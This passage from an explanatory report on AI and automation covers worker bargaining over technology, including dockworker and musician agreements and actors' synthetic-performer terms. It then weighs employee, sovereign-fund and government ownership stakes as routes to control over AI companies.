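They also compared 922 plants whose owners introduced an ESOP with similar plants that had none. Over the following years, the share of ESOP plants using AI rose by an extra 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 0.5%, and the share using robots rose by an extra 0.6 points, from 1.3%. This before-and-after comparison is more persuasive than comparing different companies in a single year, but a firm may introduce a share plan as part of a wider modernisation that also includes new technology.

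If ownership itself encouraged adoption, firms whose workers hold larger stakes should adopt more, but the results are mixed. Plants were more likely to adopt both robots and AI when their workers had more money in the plan, though prosperous companies would tend to have richer plans anyway. Among listed companies, the plan's size relative to the firm's total equity was weakly linked to adopting robots and not linked to adopting AI.

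The AI in these data also differs from the software that threatens office jobs. A plant counted as an adopter if it advertised for skills such as machine learning or computer vision, so it was probably recruiting specialists. An insurer that rented ready-made software to process claims might never advertise for those skills. The data end in 2022, before most companies had access to AI agents that could do whole office tasks.

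Employee-owned plants also increased their job advertisements more than other plants did after adopting either technology. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, find that plants with robots ended up with about 15% more employment than similar plants without them, partly because the plants without robots lost jobs. Worker-owners in a plant with robots can support them and still expect to keep their jobs, because much of the loss falls on workers at competing plants. The insurer's handlers would have much less reason to vote for the software if it was going to replace half of them.

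## What workers obtained when they could refuse automation

Some workers have been able to stop or delay automation without owning any part of the firm introducing it. American dockworkers and musicians did so in the mid-twentieth century, and dockworkers and actors have bargained over automation since 2024. These are the closest real cases to a rule that lets firms automate only on agreed terms, although in each case the condition came from a union's bargaining power rather than a law.

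### The Pacific docks in 1960

Before containers, longshoremen loaded and unloaded ships largely piece by piece. On the Pacific coast their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), enforced rules that limited the weight of each load, fixed the size of work gangs and made employers pay for some cargo to be handled twice. Under one custom, "four-on four-off", half the men in a ship's hold rested while the other half worked. An employer who bought forklifts could save little labour while these rules applied.

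In October 1960 the union in effect sold its work rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machinery and stop hiring "unnecessary men". A gang needed eight men in the hold to load cargo by hand, but only four if machines did the stowing. Employers could not simply make each man work harder, which the agreement called "speed up".

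In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machines reduced the available hours, but not if a fall in trade did. It also paid for benefits such as early retirement. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* quotes the aim of protecting workers "against the impact of the machines". Only men who were already fully registered could benefit, so casual workers and future recruits got nothing.

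The union also gave up most of its power to refuse future machines. If the union and the employer disagreed on how many people a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until the grievance procedure settled the dispute. A stoppage that breached the agreement could cut the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the $5 million.

Employers mechanised, but at first trade grew so fast that there was plenty of work. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the Vietnam War helped keep the port of San Francisco busy, and $13 million had built up in the fund by 1966. The union voted to pay $1,200 to each of the coast's 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The next agreement raised retirement payments to $13,000 but dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, while Oakland was investing heavily in container cranes. Before their 1971 strike,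 the dockworkers were again asking for a guaranteed full week's work or pay.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that longshoremen had suffered a setback but that it was "only temporary", according to Air Freight News. Fairley had taken part in the negotiations, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, full-time workers on the Pacific docks are now very well paid. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts their average earnings at $243,000 in 2024, with a pay guarantee and a pension of up to $97,680 a year. The average covers only full-time registered members and does not show what happened to people the ports would have hired without the machines.

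The union has struggled to recover the control it sold. In a letter about a terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) still cited the 1960 agreement as a landmark in modernising the ports. The 2023 contract set the number of mechanics at automated terminals, but S&P Global reported that the union had less success offsetting its earlier concessions on automation.

### A royalty on containers

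Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Containers threatened their work because cheaper labour could pack the goods inland, leaving dockworkers to move only the sealed box. The ILA and the New York employers could not agree on how much employers should pay for using containers, so a three-member arbitration board set the amount in November 1960.

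The board's award, reprinted in the *Master Contract* of USMX, the employers' alliance, made employers pay 35 cents a ton for containers on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ships and $1 on ships fitted mainly for containers. The charge applied only to containers that non-union labour had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The union could later ask for a higher charge if containers did substantially more damage to employment, and employers could ask for a lower one if the damage was small.

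These container royalties still exist. The union won further charges in 1971, 1977 and later. Under the current contract, the charges total $5.60 a ton, including a small levy for packing stations and training. An employer pays $56 on a container with 10 tons of cargo. About $20 of that supplements dockworkers' wages, $25 pays for their health care, and the rest supports local benefits and the packing stations. The original charge is still $1 a ton, so inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value.

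Employers pay less where they have alternatives, so the union could charge a high price only for cargo that its members had to handle. In 2015 the ILA and employers cut the combined charge on Caribbean trade through several southern ports from $5.10 to 55 cents a ton, because carriers that used ILA labour were finding it hard to compete on those routes.

The royalties did not stop containers from taking over most general cargo. Unlike the Pacific fund, the royalties also benefit workers hired later, once they qualify, but people the ports never hired receive nothing.

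### The 2025 dock contract

The ILA took a harder line on automation in its latest negotiations, refusing to accept even semi-automation (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*). About 45,000 longshoremen went on strike for three days in October 2024. According to Fortune (2025), they returned to work once employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, the two sides settled the automation terms in January 2025, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract. It took effect retroactively and runs until September 30, 2030.

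Harold Daggett, the union's president, said the contract gave "full protections against automation", but the signed terms are narrower. They ban terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction", as well as remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. Employers may still install new semi-automated cranes to stack containers in the yard, and operators may control them remotely. Employers must have at least one operator per crane whenever ships and trucks are being served at the same time.

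In January, Fortune's anonymous source said ports would have to hire new workers whenever they introduced modernising technology. The technology article of the signed contract has no such general rule. It requires the two sides to settle staffing and worker protections before the technology goes into use, or to complete a set procedure:

1. The employer notifies the union before it buys the technology.
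2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate.
3. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute.
4. If the committee fails, the case goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days.
5. The arbitrator makes a binding decision within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

The union can therefore delay most new equipment by about seven months plus the length of the hearing, but it can't veto it. This is still a stronger position than the Pacific union accepted in 1960, when the employer's staffing plan applied during a dispute. Here the new equipment has to wait, so delay costs the employer money.

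An employer that breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund, or $3.65 million a year. A terminal that cut 50 jobs costing $100,000 a year each would save $5 million a year, so the fine alone might not deter it. The union has a stronger sanction in its right to withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge a violation.

New dockworkers get the same protections but start on much lower pay. In the first year of the contract, a recruit earned $27 an hour and an experienced worker $45. In the last year the rates will be $30 and $63. Recruits reach the top rate after four years in which they work at least 800 hours, provided the ports still have that much work for them.

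### The musicians' recording ban

By the 1940s, radio stations could play records instead of hiring bands. Musicians had an unusual advantage because record companies needed them to make the records that were replacing them. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, barred its members from making records starting August 1, 1942. The labels anticipated the ban and spent the last week of July recording stars such as Judy Garland and Bing Crosby, according to 99% Invisible's *One Year*. The ban also didn't stop broadcasters from playing old records.

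In February 1943 the union offered to return to work if the labels paid a royalty on each record for it to distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* says the companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled, and asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back. Decca eventually gave in. After Petrillo rejected an appeal from President Roosevelt in October 1944, NBC and CBS, the broadcasters linked to Decca's main rivals, accepted similar terms.

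The Music Performance Trust Fund, which now distributes the royalties, gives the rate as 2.5% of the labels' gross revenue. Stereophile (1987) gives it as between a quarter of a cent and 5 cents per record, which is roughly consistent, since 2.5% of a $1 record is 2.5 cents. From 1943 to 1947 the royalties raised $4.5 million, which the union divided among its local branches according to their membership. The branches spent the money on free public concerts, which gave musicians the kind of work that records had displaced. The American Federation of Musicians says the fund became the world's largest single employer of live musicians.

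In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which made the original arrangement illegal by banning most employer payments to unions. The musicians stopped recording again in January 1948 and won a replacement fund. An independent trustee now runs it, and the major labels still pay into it, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*.

The fund has never come close to replacing musicians' lost income. AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund* reports that in 2004 it supported 11,000 performances and paid $10 million in wages, or about $900 per performance, shared among everyone who played. The union's membership has also fallen by more than 75% since the 1980s, according to an estimate cited in Brooklyn Law School's *Hot Labor Summer Meets Hollywood*, though recorded music is unlikely to be the only cause.

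### Synthetic actors

The nearest modern equivalent of the musicians' royalty is in American advertising, where the actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated a three-year commercials contract that sets a price for using synthetic performers. These are computer-generated figures that look like real people but are not recognisable as anyone in particular. If the commercial also shows at least one human actor covered by the contract, the producer pays the union's benefit funds one and a half times the minimum fee for a filming session, plus the usual benefit contributions. The producer also pays any fees that would be due for showing the commercial.

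Suppose the session fee is $800. The producer would pay $988 for a human actor, including benefit contributions at the standard rate of 23.5%, and $1,482 for a synthetic performer. The producer might still save on travel and studio time, but not on fees. Because this charge is based on an actor's pay, it doesn't fall as software gets cheaper, unlike a robot tax based on the price of the machine.

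The contract protects actors least when a commercial shows no human actor at all. In that case, it sets no minimum payment and only requires the producer to bargain in good faith. Producers also promise not to use synthetic performers mainly to save money. If they break this promise, they owe the benefit funds everything a human would have earned.

SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek a similar payment in film and television, which people in the industry called the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. The studios refused, and two studio sources told TheWrap for *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that they did not want to set a price for something they had not yet done.

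The contract that members approved in 2026 instead relies on a test. Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They must also show that a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a real actor who is paid for its use, could not do as well, and they must notify the union and bargain first. If they break these terms, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages greater than a human actor's pay.

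Nobody has defined "significant additional value", so an arbitrator could interpret it strictly or loosely. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will deter studios and that the process, which should take about a month, will inconvenience them. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some members fear studios will face little constraint. The contract runs until June 30, 2030, and the union can't strike over synthetic actors before then. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts turnout at only 19.25%, so the large majority is weak evidence of how most members feel.

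The two contracts also differ on training data. Advertisers need the union's consent before they use performances to train generative AI. A film studio that licenses its performances to an outside AI company only has to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including whether actors should receive anything.

### A right to consent

All these workers relied on strikes or the threat of them. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a booklet by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, proposes giving workers the legal power to refuse automation. The booklet, which the University of Oxford's AI ethics institute hosts, summarises proposals from a report that Spain's labour ministry commissioned and released in February 2026.

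Under the main proposal, works councils could shape, approve or veto any AI system that affects work, from recruitment and monitoring to production. In Spain, this would apply to firms with more than 50 employees. In multinational companies, a system would need majorities on both the company's board and its European Works Council, an elected body that now has only the right to be informed and consulted. More than 1,000 large companies have such a council. The company would pay for two experts a year to advise the council, one of them a specialist in AI.

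The proposal names no arbitrator to break a deadlock, so either body could block a system. That is a stronger right than the dockworkers have. The committee also wants workers to hold half the board seats at firms with more than 1,000 employees, compared with the one-third Germany requires at smaller companies.

A right to consent, unlike a right to be paid, lets workers turn the money down. Under de Blasio's permit plan, an insurer could have dismissed its claims handlers once it met fixed terms. If the handlers had a veto, the insurer would have to offer a payment they would accept. Suppose the 200 dismissed handlers could each earn $45,000 elsewhere instead of $60,000. Together they would lose $3 million a year, while the insurer's owners would gain $9 million, so any yearly payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. If the handlers could find no other work, they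 would lose $12 million a year, more than the owners could cover from their gain.

The works council, however, would represent all 400 employees. The 200 who would keep their jobs might approve the software in return for a bonus for themselves, much as the Pacific union secured payments for registered men only. A veto at one company is also weaker than one held by a union across a whole coast or industry. If one insurer's staff refused the software, a rival with no works council could adopt it and take the insurer's customers.

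On the first point of comparison with payment, the committee says workers should influence the technology itself. It hopes they would steer firms towards systems that make jobs better and more productive. A council could, for example, accept software that checks a handler's decisions and reject software that makes them, even if the second paid more. This is still a proposal, and the committee thought the latest reform of European Works Councils was unlikely to include it.

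### How far the cases agree

| Case | What workers could withhold | Main form of payment | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific docks, 1960 | Cargo handling and the work rules | Income guarantee, retirement money | Men already fully registered |
| Container royalties | Cargo handling | Wage supplements, health care | Current dockworkers who qualify |
| Musicians, 1942–44 | New recordings | Paid work at free concerts | Musicians hired for the concerts |
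| Docks, 2025 | Cargo handling | Higher pay, staffing rules | Current dockworkers; recruits start on less |
| Commercials, 2025 | Performances | Payments to benefit funds | Members who qualify for benefits |
| Film and television, 2026 | Performances | None fixed; possible damages | Depends on the dispute |

Payments mostly went to people who already had the work. The clearest exception was the musicians' fund, which could hire people who had never made a record. But only the Pacific fund formally excluded everyone who came later. None of the arrangements was designed to support displaced people who moved into other occupations.

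Workers did not receive shares in the companies or a claim on their profits in any of these cases. The container royalty comes closest to ownership because it has lasted more than 60 years and grows with the volume of cargo. But dockworkers can't sell it, and it depends on a contract that the two sides renegotiate every few years. Workers did gain some control over technology through staffing rules and joint committees, without needing votes as shareholders.

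The clearest common factor in these cases is leverage. Each group controlled something that employers could not easily get elsewhere, and payments fell where employers had alternatives, as on the Caribbean routes. The cases are therefore unrepresentative, because most workers who lose tasks to machines have no such leverage. A claims handler who refused to cooperate with new software, for example, would probably just lose the job sooner.

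### When AI can replace the strikers

A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Once software can settle claims reliably, a strike by the insurer's claims handlers would do the company almost no harm. They would have more power earlier, while the company still needed their records to train the software and their judgement to correct it. The musicians had a similar advantage, although the labels' stock of old recordings weakened it. A trained AI model would weaken workers' position more than old recordings did, because it can produce new work after people stop cooperating.

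Both of the actors' contracts restrict the use of digital replicas during a strike, so that a studio can't replace a striking actor with a copy of that actor. These clauses do not mention synthetic performers, which are not copies of any real person, so studios might use them in a future strike.

Dockworkers are better placed for now because cargo has to pass through a particular place and cranes need repair. The ban on remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes helps preserve this advantage, since a remote operator could work far from any picket line. Automation at the Pacific terminals has already made mechanics more important to the union. If robots could do the repairs, the dockworkers would lose that leverage too. The main dock and screen contracts both expire in 2030, when employers will bargain again, backed by whatever AI and robots they have by then.

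A legal right to refuse automation would depend on legislators rather than on workers' ability to stop production, and legislators can take it away, as the musicians learned in 1947.

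## Do shares bring control over AI companies?

A shareholder's vote could still count after software has replaced a company's staff, because it doesn't depend on the power to stop work. But owning shares rarely lets anyone decide how a company uses its machines. The insurer's managers, for example, bought the claims software without asking shareholders.

Shareholders who dislike such a decision can vote against directors at the annual meeting. They can also submit a proposal, although most shareholder proposals in the United States don't bind the company even when they pass. A large investor may get a board seat and, with enough allies on the board, replace the chief executive. Some investors have a contract or a special share that lets them veto particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. Others threaten to sell their shares, which worries managers mainly if the sale would lower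 the share price.

Under American company law, directors must generally serve the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a director appointed by a public fund could not openly put displaced workers first. Sanders's bill would override this rule for the directors its commission chose.

### Shares with unequal votes

Many technology founders keep shares with extra votes when they sell part of their company. Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and investors own 90 million with one vote each. The founder has 100 million votes to the investors' 90 million, and so controls the board with 10% of the shares.

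If a founder owns a fraction f of the shares, with v votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the vote is

vf / (vf + 1 − f).

If a founder's shares carry v votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when they own more than 1/(v + 1) of the capital. With ten votes per share, a founder needs just over 1/11 of the capital, or about 9.1%, to outvote everyone else.

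The table shows what a public fund would get if this company issued new shares to it.

| New shares for the fund | Fund's capital | Fund's votes | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 52.6% |
| 5.3 million with one vote | 5% | 2.7% | 51.2% |
| 100 million with one vote | 50% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 10 million with ten votes, 90 million with one | 50% | 50% | 26.3% |

Giving the fund a 5% stake would leave the founder in charge. Even if the fund held half the capital in ordinary shares, it would only have as many votes as the founder, so it matters that Sanders's bill claims shares of every class.

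Palantir sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. Its founders Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen control the board in perpetuity, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). Norway's sovereign wealth fund held 1.22% of the shares but only 0.89% of the votes. It supported all three shareholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting, including one for a human rights review, although they had little or no chance of passing.

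The leading AI developers separate ownership from control in other ways. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation with about a quarter of the shares appoints the company's board. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company but can elect a majority of its directors. Under either structure, a government with 5% of the shares would have little more say than any other small investor.

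### Who votes the workers' shares

Workers who own shares through a trust usually don't vote them. In a private American company with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), the trustee votes the shares on most matters, including the election of directors. Workers can tell the trustee how to vote only on a few major decisions, such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of nearly all the company's assets, and only for shares already in their own accounts. In listed companies, they can do so on every vote.

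In the earlier example of a 100-person firm, a trust held a 20% stake, and after four years 40% of the trust's shares were in workers' accounts. The workers would therefore direct 8% of the votes on a merger. They would have no vote on replacing 40 workers with machines, because buying equipment is not on the list of decisions they vote on.

The company's board normally appoints the trustee, who then votes in board elections. The trustee has a legal duty to protect the value of workers' accounts rather than their jobs, and machines that raise profits also raise that value. Private companies may let employees elect directors, but the law doesn't require it and few do.

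In an employee ownership trust, the trustees permanently hold the voting rights to all the shares. How much say staff have depends on the trust's rules, which may give them one or two trustee seats or none. At John Lewis, staff elect a council that chooses some of the company's directors. British trusts have sometimes left the former owner in control, but since October 2024 sellers have been able to get tax relief only if they don't keep control of the trust. Worker cooperatives are the main exception, since each member has one vote in choosing the board.

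### How Norway votes its shares

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue abroad, is the best-documented case of a state owning shares. According to Trellis, it was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025 and held shares in 7,200 companies, owning an average of 1.5% of each.

Norway's Ministry of Finance sets the mandate for the country's wealth fund and answers to parliament. The central bank, Norges Bank, runs the fund through its investment arm. Under the mandate, its managers seek the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, and they pursue goals such as lower carbon emissions within that aim.

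According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*, the fund voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 shareholder meetings that year and followed the board's recommendation 94% of the time. It opposed 315 executive pay packages. It also voted against the chair at 339 American companies, because it prefers the chair and the chief executive to be different people. It backed 23% of shareholder proposals on sustainability and often found the others too prescriptive.

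The fund's governance chief, Carine Smith Ihenacho, writes that it does not "dictate operational decisions". Replacing staff with software is an operational decision, so a fund that followed Norway's practice would leave it to the company's managers.

### Whether companies respond

The fund does influence other investors. Since 2021 it has published its votes five days before each meeting. Other shareholders can still change their votes after the announcement at some meetings but not at others, because voting deadlines vary for administrative reasons unrelated to the company or the fund. Comparing the two groups of meetings therefore comes close to an experiment.

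*Leading by Example* (Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich, 2026) made this comparison and found that when the fund announced it would oppose management, opposition from other shareholders rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Its support for a shareholder proposal raised other investors' support by 4.8 points. A negative recommendation from ISS, a firm that advises investors how to vote, is associated with a 12-point rise in opposition. Wegerich works for the fund's manager, but the method leaves little room for that to affect the result.

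An extra 2.8 points of opposition rarely decides an election, since a director with 90% support would still have about 87%. But directors seem to notice, as each additional percentage point of opposition raised the probability that a director left within two years by 2.1%. A related study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog finds that the fund sways other voters more when it has met the company before the vote, perhaps because they assume it learned something at the meeting.

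There is less evidence that the fund changes what companies do. The fund examined 59 companies that it had urged to adopt net-zero emissions targets. Seventeen percent, or about ten, adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not approached. The fund ran this test on itself, and ten companies is a small number. The environmental group Future in Our Hands reviewed the fund's votes at 12 oil and gas developers and concluded that the fund was falling short of its climate aims, according to KFGO.

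Selling shares has achieved even less. Between 2015 and 2025, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies from the fund on the advice of the independent Council on Ethics and lifted 20 exclusions (*The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*). *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) examined two decades of exclusions and found that only 14% of the companies changed enough to return. On average, the fund had owned 1.5% of each company, and its sales caused no lasting fall in their share prices.

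Berle and colleagues find it puzzling that most excluded companies did not reform, since doing so could have saved them money. Investors earned about 5% a year more on excluded companies than standard models predict, which suggests that these companies pay more to raise money. The premium disappeared once the fund lifted an exclusion. But for some excluded companies, such as tobacco companies, reform would mean giving up their main business.

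### Norway and the technology companies

A fund's threat to sell its shares is weakest against companies too valuable to leave out. In November 2025, Norway's parliament paused ethical exclusions from the country's wealth fund while the government rewrote the rules. The pause let the fund keep its shares in Microsoft and Amazon, whose links with Israel's war in Gaza could have forced it to sell, according to Bloomberg Government's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025).

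*The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that a large enough company is now safe from divestment whatever it does. Under the interim rules, the Council on Ethics can no longer recommend excluding companies and passes its concerns to Norges Bank without publishing them.

In October 2026, a government-appointed committee proposed that Norges Bank normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails. The bank would choose the measure, and the council would only assess the risk, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Parliament makes the final decision.

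The episode shows that the fund is under democratic control, because elected politicians changed its rules within days. But they used that control to protect the fund's returns. An American fund that held mostly AI shares would face even stronger pressure to do the same, since it could not sell its shares in an AI company without giving up much of its income.

### Intel and US Steel

The US government's recent deals show that a stake's financial value can have little to do with the control it gives. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion in grants for the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10%, at $20.47 a share. According to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*, the shares traded at around $120 by June 2026, which would make the stake worth about $52 billion.

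The government has no seat on Intel's board. Its shares carry votes under the terms Intel announced, although Better Than Random describes the stake as having no voting rights. The government agreed to cast those votes with the board on most matters. It can also buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, which discourages Intel from doing so. Otherwise, the deal strengthens Intel's managers, because a tenth of the votes will usually support them.

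In June 2025 the government took a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. A golden share is a single share that carries a veto. This one pays no dividends, but it lets the president block plant closures and some production decisions, according to the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The veto has no end date.

A golden share in an AI company could in principle cover decisions such as releasing a model or selling it abroad. It would not require diluting existing shareholders or valuing the company, but it would give the public no money.

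### Owner and regulator at once

The conflict of interest in OpenAI's proposed gift would grow with the size of the government's stake. If the government owned half of a developer, a safety rule that cut the developer's value by $20 billion would cost the public fund $10 billion. That would give officials a reason to seek a weaker rule.

The American Action Forum warns that companies would use this connection to seek rules that keep out new competitors. It also expects customers to choose AI tools for political reasons, asking "who do you know at the White House?" instead of which product is best. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* raises the AI-specific concern that the state would become part owner of companies that influence what people read and believe. A president who could choose these companies' directors might be able to change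 how a chatbot discusses an election without censorship laws.

A government can also pressure a company into the deal itself. In *Equity as Tribute* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models a government that can threaten a company with harmful policy before negotiating for a stake. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and a threatened export ban would reduce that to $80 billion. If the government offers to drop the ban in return for a free 10% stake, the owners will accept, because they keep $90 billion. They are still $10 billion worse off than if the government had never made the threat, so their consent doesn't show that the deal benefits them.

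In Gans's model, a passive government stake may still improve policy if the government can't threaten the company first, because politicians otherwise give too little weight to shareholders' losses. The model supports a cap on the size of the stake and a minimum price equal to what the shares would be worth without the deal. In the example, the government would have to pay $10 billion for its 10%, so it would gain nothing by threatening the company. Such a rule would also seem to forbid gifts like the 5% that OpenAI has discussed. The minimum price would be hard to set, since the market price of a threatened company's shares already reflects the threat.

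The Trump administration has followed no such rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts roughly 20 companies in which the government holds shares, golden shares or rights to buy shares, according to Fortune (2026). The terms differ by company. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in the rare earths miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price and a buyer for ten years. MP Materials agreed not to buy back its own shares, according to The New Republic's *Don’t Let Trump Define What State Capitalism Can Be*. Nvidia and AMD instead agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling chips in China.

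The Roosevelt Institute points out that officials made these deals without Congress. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but more than 16 months later the fund had not been set up. As a result, the government has no common rules for voting its various shares. Norway's fund managers apply the same published guidelines to every company, which makes it harder to reward a friend or punish a critic.

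A fund with its own trustees could introduce such rules, but someone has to appoint them. Under Sanders's bill, four commissioners from one party could outvote the other three and direct half the shareholder votes at every large American AI company.

### Pressure without ownership

The US government can also put pressure on an AI developer without owning any of it. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts. The Next Web describes the dispute in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

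In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

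Supporters of public ownership can fairly cite this dispute, because the Pentagon owned no shares in Anthropic and still imposed a heavy penalty on it. That weakens the argument that keeping the government out of the boardroom keeps companies independent of it. But the dispute also shows the value of independence, since Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, explain its reasons in public and make the government defend its actions in court, where one judge sided with the company on appeal.

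If the government had controlled Anthropic's board, it could have replaced the directors who refused. A regulator has to act under a particular law and give reasons that a court can examine, whereas a shareholder can vote out a director without giving any reason, although judges might still hold a government shareholder to constitutional limits. Ownership would therefore have given the government more power over Anthropic, of a kind against which courts offer the least protection.

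### The democratic case for public stakes

Wilkins and Tucker, both of the Roosevelt Institute, argue that the current arrangement is already undemocratic. Voters don't elect OpenAI's board and have no say in whether a chatbot is designed to put accuracy ahead of keeping users hooked, or whether a data centre runs on gas. Markets respond only to what people buy. Wilkins and Tucker write that with shares, officials could represent citizens' preferences in the boardroom.

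They consider this more important than the money because they expect even a large fund to receive only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends. They also value speed. Grants and antitrust cases take years, while the golden share let the government force US Steel to reopen a unionised plant in Granite City, Illinois, within months. As evidence that public shareholders can serve wider aims, they cite Norway's votes on executive pay and women's employment, and French and Singaporean funds that press companies on climate and social goals.

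Wilkins and Tucker accept most of the critics' warnings about who would use these powers. A cautious government might never oppose management, and a corrupt one might use board seats to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to supervise the government's votes the way it supervises regulators. They also expect later governments to improve on Trump's deals, much as Franklin Roosevelt expanded the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a lending agency created in 1932 under his predecessor, Herbert Hoover.

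That precedent could help or harm, because a fund designed by a careful government may pass to a reckless one. Congressional oversight would help least when the president's party controls Congress, and Congress has had no part in the deals so far. Elections are also an imprecise way to instruct a board, because voters choose a president on dozens of issues and the result is little guide to whether an AI company should sell software that replaces claims handlers.

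Norway is also a weaker precedent than Wilkins and Tucker suggest. Its fund buys small stakes in foreign companies that the Norwegian state mostly doesn't regulate, so the fund has little power to abuse. A fund with half the votes in American AI companies could do far more good or harm. The Granite City case is closer to what they have in mind, but the decision there was up to the president, and workers at a plant he cared less about would not have had that help.

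Their case is strongest for public control under published rules, with a legislature that can check how officials vote the shares, and much weaker for stakes that a president negotiates alone.

### Who receives the income and who decides

| Arrangement | Who receives the income | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's 1.5% stakes | The Norwegian state | Managers and other shareholders, whom the fund can persuade |
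| US stake in Intel | The US government | Intel's board, with the government's votes behind it on most matters |
| Golden share in US Steel | Nobody, as it pays no dividend | The president, on closures and some production |
| Gift of 5% of an AI company | The public | Whoever controlled the company before |
| Half the shares, as in Sanders's bill | The public, if Congress agrees | Commissioners, who can block but not pass a proposal alone |
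| Nonvoting shares, as Baker proposes | The US government | Existing shareholders and managers |
| ESOP in a private company | Workers, mostly after they leave | The board and a trustee it usually appoints |
| Employee ownership trust | Current staff | Trustees and the board they choose |
| Worker cooperative | Current members | Members, with one vote each |

The cooperative is the only arrangement in which the people who receive the income also choose the board, and none of the leading AI developers is a cooperative. In the other arrangements, an official, a trustee or a manager makes the decision for them. The insurer's claims handlers could gain from a public fund and still depend on commissioners in Washington to care about their jobs.

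## Does widely spread ownership last?

Votes and dividends help the public only while the public owns the shares. Even if a government gives every citizen an equal stake, a few people can own most of the shares ten years later.

Poorer owners often have good reasons to sell early. Suppose a woman receives shares worth $1,000 that pay $40 a year in dividends, and she owes $1,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. If she sells the shares and clears the debt, she gives up $40 a year but saves $200 in interest. The buyer may also know more than the seller, as when a factory manager who has seen the order book buys shares from workers who haven't.

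Equal stakes become unequal even if nobody sells. If two people each own $10,000 of shares that return 5% a year, the one who spends the income still has $10,000 after 30 years, while the one who reinvests it has about $43,000. A later government can also abolish a public stake.

### Britain's small shareholders

In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government sold state-owned companies such as British Telecom and British Gas, and encouraged ordinary people to buy the shares at low prices. Buyers could resell their shares immediately. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, fewer than 3 million adults in Great Britain owned shares in 1979 and more than 11 million did in 1991.

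Many of them soon took their profit. A table in Hansard from December 1993 gives the number of shareholdings on each company's register.

| Company | Year of sale | Shareholdings at the sale | Shareholdings in 1992 or 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Gas | 1986 | 4.41 million | 2.04 million |
| BAA (airports) | 1987 | 2.19 million | 0.56 million |
| Rolls-Royce | 1987 | 1.99 million | 0.56 million |
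| British Airways | 1987 | 1.2 million | 0.25 million |
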